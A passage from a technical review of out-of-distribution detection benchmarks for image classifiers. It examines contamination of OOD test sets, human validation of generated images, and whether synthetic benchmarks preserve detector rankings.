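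Long and colleagues treat CLIP as a "referee" and assume that it has seen all the data in their benchmark and that its features are therefore accurate for both ID and OOD images. Outsiders cannot check whether CLIP has seen the photographs, because OpenAI has not released its training set. CLIP cannot have seen the generated images, because Long and colleagues made them in 2024, three years after its release.

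An encoder's prior exposure to the images is not necessarily an advantage either. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10's photographs but never on generated images might exaggerate the distance between them. A newer encoder may have trained on web images from the same generator, with the prompts as captions, and could then place a poor image of a truck close to real trucks. Laria and colleagues also note that versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP text encoders to process prompts. A small CLIP distance between its images and a class name may partly reflect this shared component.

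Encoders also miss differences that their training did not emphasise. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that CLIP is poor at telling aircraft variants apart and represents the type of an industrial part better than a scratch on it. A near-OOD set with such subtle differences could look like ID data.

The scrambled patches in Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD images are a harder case for IS-OOD. Its matrix was learned from class names and descriptions of style and image quality, which would not normally describe an object cut into pieces and rearranged, so it is unclear whether IS-OOD would treat scrambling as a change in meaning or in appearance. Measuring both shifts on shuffled photographs, like those suggested earlier for testing FID, would show how IS-OOD treats it.

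## Contamination, difficulty and model rankings

An OOD set can be at the intended distance from the training data in every feature space and still contain images of the training classes. FID, KID and the CLIP distances summarise thousands of images in one number, so a few hundred ordinary trucks in a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10 would hardly change them. To find such contamination, someone has to look at the images. Contamination and difficulty both lower a detector's AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues treat the low scores on their near-OOD sets as a sign of a more effective benchmark, which assumes that difficulty is the cause.

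### Hand inspection of ImageNet's OOD sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen datasets used as OOD data for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
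| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The twelfth, a version of Textures without four overlapping categories, still had 20.0%. The percentages exclude unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The sampling error for Places, with about 400 images, is roughly five points either way.

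Some of the contamination is categorical: a class in the OOD set overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, Places has hayfields and ImageNet has hay. The rest is incidental, such as a plane that happens to appear in a photograph of the sky. Comparing class names can reveal categorical contamination but not incidental contamination.

Contamination lowers the measured performance of good detectors most. In one photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the image because its confidence was low. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect with the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Removing the contaminated images from Species improved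 the transformer's FPR by 25.6% with softmax confidence and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had understated the difference between the two scores.

Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) note in *ClusterMine* that the group of benchmarks containing Places is still widely used, but they chose six sets with less overlap for their own experiments.

### Building a clean set

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose candidate classes from existing datasets and websites, 35 of them from Species, and checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. They rejected a class if it fitted any of the keywords that define an ImageNet class. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because one keyword is "orangutan", although the Latin name beside it refers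 only to the Bornean species.

They then checked every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the thousand classes. They removed an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the new object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

Such care is necessary because people also miss ID objects. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no ImageNet class. Two trained annotators judged each image independently, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements. Of the 474 images that the earlier project had marked "no ImageNet class", 197 (41.6%) contained an object from an ImageNet class,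 205 were OOD and 72 remained ambiguous. The final benchmark has 655 images, each with an agreed name for what it shows.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also compared how hard the OOD sets are. The table gives the lowest FPR across 21 detection scores with one strong classifier, EVA02-L, next to the contamination found by hand.

| OOD set | Contamination | Lowest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
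| NINCO | Removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Removed by hand | 65.0% |

The hardest set is one of the two clean ones, and the most contaminated set ranks in the middle for difficulty. Difficulty therefore doesn't indicate whether a set is clean.

One test also gives direct evidence that the difficulty of Fi-ImageNet-1k is genuine. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the vision-language model SigLIP2 the correct names of the new objects, its FPR fell to 6.0%. If many of the images had shown ImageNet classes, the extra names should not have helped so much. A benchmark maker could use the same test on generated images of real objects, but not on scrambled patches, which have no names.

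A clean set can have other weaknesses. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that many current models are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, so these models may already have seen similar images.

### Human checks of generated sets

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines two useful measures for generated images. Label preservation is the share of images that people judge to show the original class, and ambiguity is the share they cannot decide on. Label preservation should be high for a shifted set and low for a near-OOD set, and ambiguity should be low for both.

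Checking generated images is especially important when a benchmark maker selects those that classifiers get wrong. Suppose 2% of the images don't show their intended class, and classifiers fail on all of these and on 5% of the valid images. Keeping only the failures raises the share of invalid images from 2% to 29%.

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and kept those that four classifiers all misclassified. Graduate students then checked the images, and 679 crowdworkers completed 1,540 labelling tasks with 91.09% agreement. The final set has 4,835 images. CLIP had recognised about 94% of the unselected images, so without the human checks it would have been unclear how many of the remaining failures were due to the generator.

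Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) rely on an object detector instead. To build the benchmark in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, they add unusual details to a prompt, generate images from it, discard those in which the detector doesn't find the labelled object, and keep the remaining image that is hardest for a classifier. To validate the detector, they asked seven people about 699 images generated without it.

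| | Number of images |
|---|---|
| People and detector agree | 521 |
| Object present, but detector rejects the image | 99 |
| Object absent, but detector accepts the image | 79 |

Agreement is therefore 75%. Sivakumar and colleagues also report a figure of 84%, which they call recall in the main text and precision in the appendix. Judging by the counts, it is probably precision, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected only about one image in the whole sample, compared with about 106 for a precision of 84%. If so, about 16% of the images that the detector accepts don't show the labelled object, and the later selection for difficulty could increase this share. Each person saw a different set of about 100 images, so the study cannot show how often people agree with one another.

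Researchers can also use classifiers to check the labels. Khan and colleagues take the 96.86% accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network as confirmation that GenSyn10's images kept their classes. This is reasonable at such high accuracy, but low accuracy could be due to either the images or the networks, and only people can tell which. Dünkel and colleagues therefore had two annotators label the difficult images when testing their filter.

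### How much contamination could explain

Mukhoti and colleagues found that near-OOD images were generally harder to detect than ordinary OOD sets. With softmax entropy as the score, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached AUROCs of 83% to 89% on CIFAR-100 but 73% to 81% on the near-OOD set. Vision transformers reached 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100 and 85% to 87% on the near-OOD set.

A simple model shows how contamination could produce such a gap. Let $q$ be the share of the OOD set that scores like ID data, and let $A$ be the detector's AUROC on the rest. A randomly drawn OOD image is genuine with probability $1-q$, and the detector then ranks it correctly against an ID image with probability $A$. Otherwise the detector can only guess. The measured AUROC is therefore

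$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)A + 0.5q$$

For DenseNet-121, the AUROC was 87.23% on CIFAR-100 and 78.81% on the near-OOD set. If the genuine near-OOD images were exactly as hard as CIFAR-100, the contamination needed to explain the whole gap would be

$$q = \frac{87.23 - 78.81}{87.23 - 50} \approx 0.23$$

This shows only what could have happened. Mukhoti and colleagues don't report how many of their images show a CIFAR-10 class, and the near-OOD images may simply be harder.

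Repeating the calculation for other networks partly tests whether contamination is the only cause. If it were, and the assumptions held, all the networks tested on one near-OOD set would give the same $q$. The table uses softmax entropy throughout. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary OOD set is CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Network | AUROC on the other CIFAR set | AUROC on near-OOD set | $q$ needed |
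|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 86.54% | 80.27% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 87.23% | 78.81% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 98.33% | 87.00% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 83.37% | 73.43% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16 | 94.62% | 80.36% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 74.02% | 51.06% | 0.96 |

For CIFAR-10, the values are close enough across networks that contamination remains a serious possibility. For CIFAR-100, they are 96% for one network and 32% for another. The contaminated share of a set doesn't depend on the network, so something else must also contribute.

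The assumption that contaminated images score exactly like ID data is also too strong. If it held, even a perfect detector could reach an AUROC of only about 70% on Places, where 59.5% of the images are contaminated, yet Rozumnyi and colleagues report 94.6%. Many of those contaminated images must score differently from ID data, perhaps because the ID object is small or in the background. If the same is true of the near-OOD set, more than 23% contamination would be needed to produce DenseNet's gap.

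Contaminated test images pull the AUROC towards 50%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different error, in which a class labelled OOD remains in the data used to fit the detector. The detector can then score the supposed outliers as more normal than the ID data. An AUROC well below 50% is therefore a reason to check the fitting data as well as the test images.

### Harder is not always better on ImageNet

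For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested 32 combinations of architecture and detection score, using six architectures with five or six scores each. They report that the generated near-OOD set had a lower AUROC than every conventional set except Species. Species was harder than the generated set in all 32 combinations. However, hand inspection found that 57% of Species is contaminated, so the hardest set in the comparison is one of the least trustworthy.

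The results contain five further exceptions that the summary omits. In these cases, ImageNet-O was harder than the generated set.

| Network | Score | ImageNet-O | Generated near-OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Softmax entropy | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Softmax confidence | 54.6% | 55.3% |
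| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Softmax entropy | 57.0% | 57.6% |

The differences are at most 1.1 points, and all the scores are close to chance. They don't overturn the general pattern for vision transformers, where the generated set was always harder than ImageNet-O.

### Whether the order of detectors is preserved

Mukhoti and colleagues have a stronger argument for their benchmark than its difficulty. They observed that detectors that do well on it broadly do well on conventional benchmarks too, and concluded that researchers might not need a separate OOD dataset to compare detectors. They showed this agreement with radar plots but gave no rank correlations. The correlations below, between the generated set and each conventional set, were calculated from their published AUROCs.

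| Conventional set | All 32 combinations | 20 vision-transformer combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Species | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Textures | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The first column overstates the agreement because vision transformers did much better than convolutional networks on most of the sets, a gap that any reasonable benchmark would show. The second column is a harder test, and the agreement is still good. The four conventional sets agree with one another at between 0.82 and 0.95 on the same 20 combinations, so the generated set agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

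Individual comparisons can still change with the benchmark. An ensemble of ViT-B/32 networks ranked sixth of the 32 on the generated set but fourteenth on ImageNet-O. A researcher choosing between two similar detectors could therefore pick a different one depending on which benchmark they used.

A preserved order also doesn't rule out contamination. If two detectors have true AUROCs $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the same share $q$ of the images scores like ID data for both, the measured difference is

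$$(1-q)(A_1 - A_2)$$

If contamination affects all detectors equally, it shrinks the differences between their scores but doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation would be the same with 5% contamination as with 50%. The order can change only if contamination affects some detectors more than others. Suppose 30% of the images in a set show ID classes, and a strong detector has an AUROC of 50% on those images and 95% on the rest. A weaker detector fails to recognise many of the ID objects, so it has 80% on those images and 90% on the rest. The strong detector then scores 81.5% overall and the weaker one 87%.

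The agreement may also reflect the models' classification accuracy rather than their ability to detect OOD inputs. With softmax confidence as the score, the generated set ranks the six architectures in the same order as their ImageNet accuracy, so accuracy alone would have predicted the ranking. To show that a synthetic benchmark adds information beyond accuracy, its makers need to compare its ranking with the accuracy ranking.

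### Synthetic and real tests of 40 segmentation models

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, made that comparison for a different task, semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. They took 40 models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and tested them on real photographs from India or taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. They then tested the same models on synthetic versions, which Stable Diffusion generated from the Cityscapes label maps and a description such as "in snow".

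The table gives the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on synthetic and real images. A value of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, which is a different requirement from preserving the models' ranking.

| Shift | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL, a larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

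The baseline was each model's score on ordinary Cityscapes validation images. For night scenes, scores on synthetic images had more than twice the baseline's correlation with real performance. For fog, the baseline's correlation was already 0.78, so images from the smaller generator added nothing, but images from SDXL helped. Synthetic tests were most useful when the real shift was large. About 500 images were enough for a stable result.

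Loiseau and colleagues also tested OOD detection, by painting objects such as elephants and bathtubs into street scenes. Across 40 models, detection results on the 656 most realistic images correlated with results on real anomalies at around 0.8. The correlation was somewhat weaker for the full set of 23,040 images, which included partial objects and odd colours. This supports the idea that synthetic OOD images can rank detectors, though the objects were mostly recognisable.

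### Outlier exposure on CIFAR-100

Another argument for the near-OOD images is that they are useful in training. In outlier exposure, a classifier learns its usual classes and also learns to spread its probability evenly across all of them for outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different outlier sets and tested them on two sets that were not used to train any of the networks.

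| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC on Places365 | AUROC on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 71.17% | 68.71% |
| SVHN | 78.79% | 72.30% | 70.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.98% | 73.23% | 72.17% |
| Near-OOD CIFAR-100 | 78.82% | 75.80% | 74.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.07% | 75.69% | 74.75% |
| 500 ImageNet classes | 78.61% | 76.44% | 74.87% |

The generated images helped about as much as the real photographs in Tiny ImageNet. The network must have learned something that carries over to photographs, so it cannot have relied only on artifacts left by the generator.

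The accuracy column offers weak evidence against heavy contamination. If many of the outliers had shown CIFAR-100 classes, the network would have learned to make uncertain predictions for its own classes, and its accuracy should have fallen noticeably. It fell by only 0.7 points, about the same as with SVHN, whose house numbers contain no CIFAR-100 class. The evidence is weak because a network that can recognise generated images could treat those as outliers without changing how it classifies photographs.

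A set that is useful for training isn't necessarily a good test. Loiseau and colleagues painted objects into images and hand-picked the realistic ones. The hand-picked set was better for testing, but training a detector on it had no clear advantage over training on the full set.

### Is an unrecognisable image a fair test?

Many of the generated near-OOD images, such as the scrambled ImageNet patches, don't show anything a person could name. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that a near-OOD image need not depict a real object if it differs from the training data in meaning but resembles it in appearance. They also argue that such images can predict performance on real ones, because the detectors keep their ranking.

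The first part of the reply has some merit, because a classifier in use can receive damaged or meaningless images, and a detector should reject them. Bitterwolf and colleagues agree, and they supply 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images, including plain black and white ones. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Three scores that often do well on photographs each failed several tests with at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image.

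These failures count against the second part of the reply. Good performance on photographs did not carry over to the unit tests, so the order of detectors can change between real and artificial images. The order may have held for the near-OOD images because they are much closer to photographs than a black square is, but a benchmark maker has to check that it holds for each new generator. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the number of failed unit tests separately and leaving the tests out of the average for natural images.

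A more basic disagreement is whether scrambled patches are OOD at all. NINCO's rules exclude any image in which an ID object is even partly visible. An image made from pieces of a truck might well break this rule, and accepting it as ID because a wheel is recognisable is arguably not an error. NINCO also excludes images without the new object, and Fi-ImageNet-1k requires every image to have a specific class outside ImageNet, so patches that show nothing nameable would fail both sets of rules. The pieces of a truck are a valid near-OOD image under Mukhoti and colleagues' definition as long as the most probable label lies outside all the training classes. As with heavily distorted images, the label has no firm basis if people disagree about whether a scrambled truck is still a truck.
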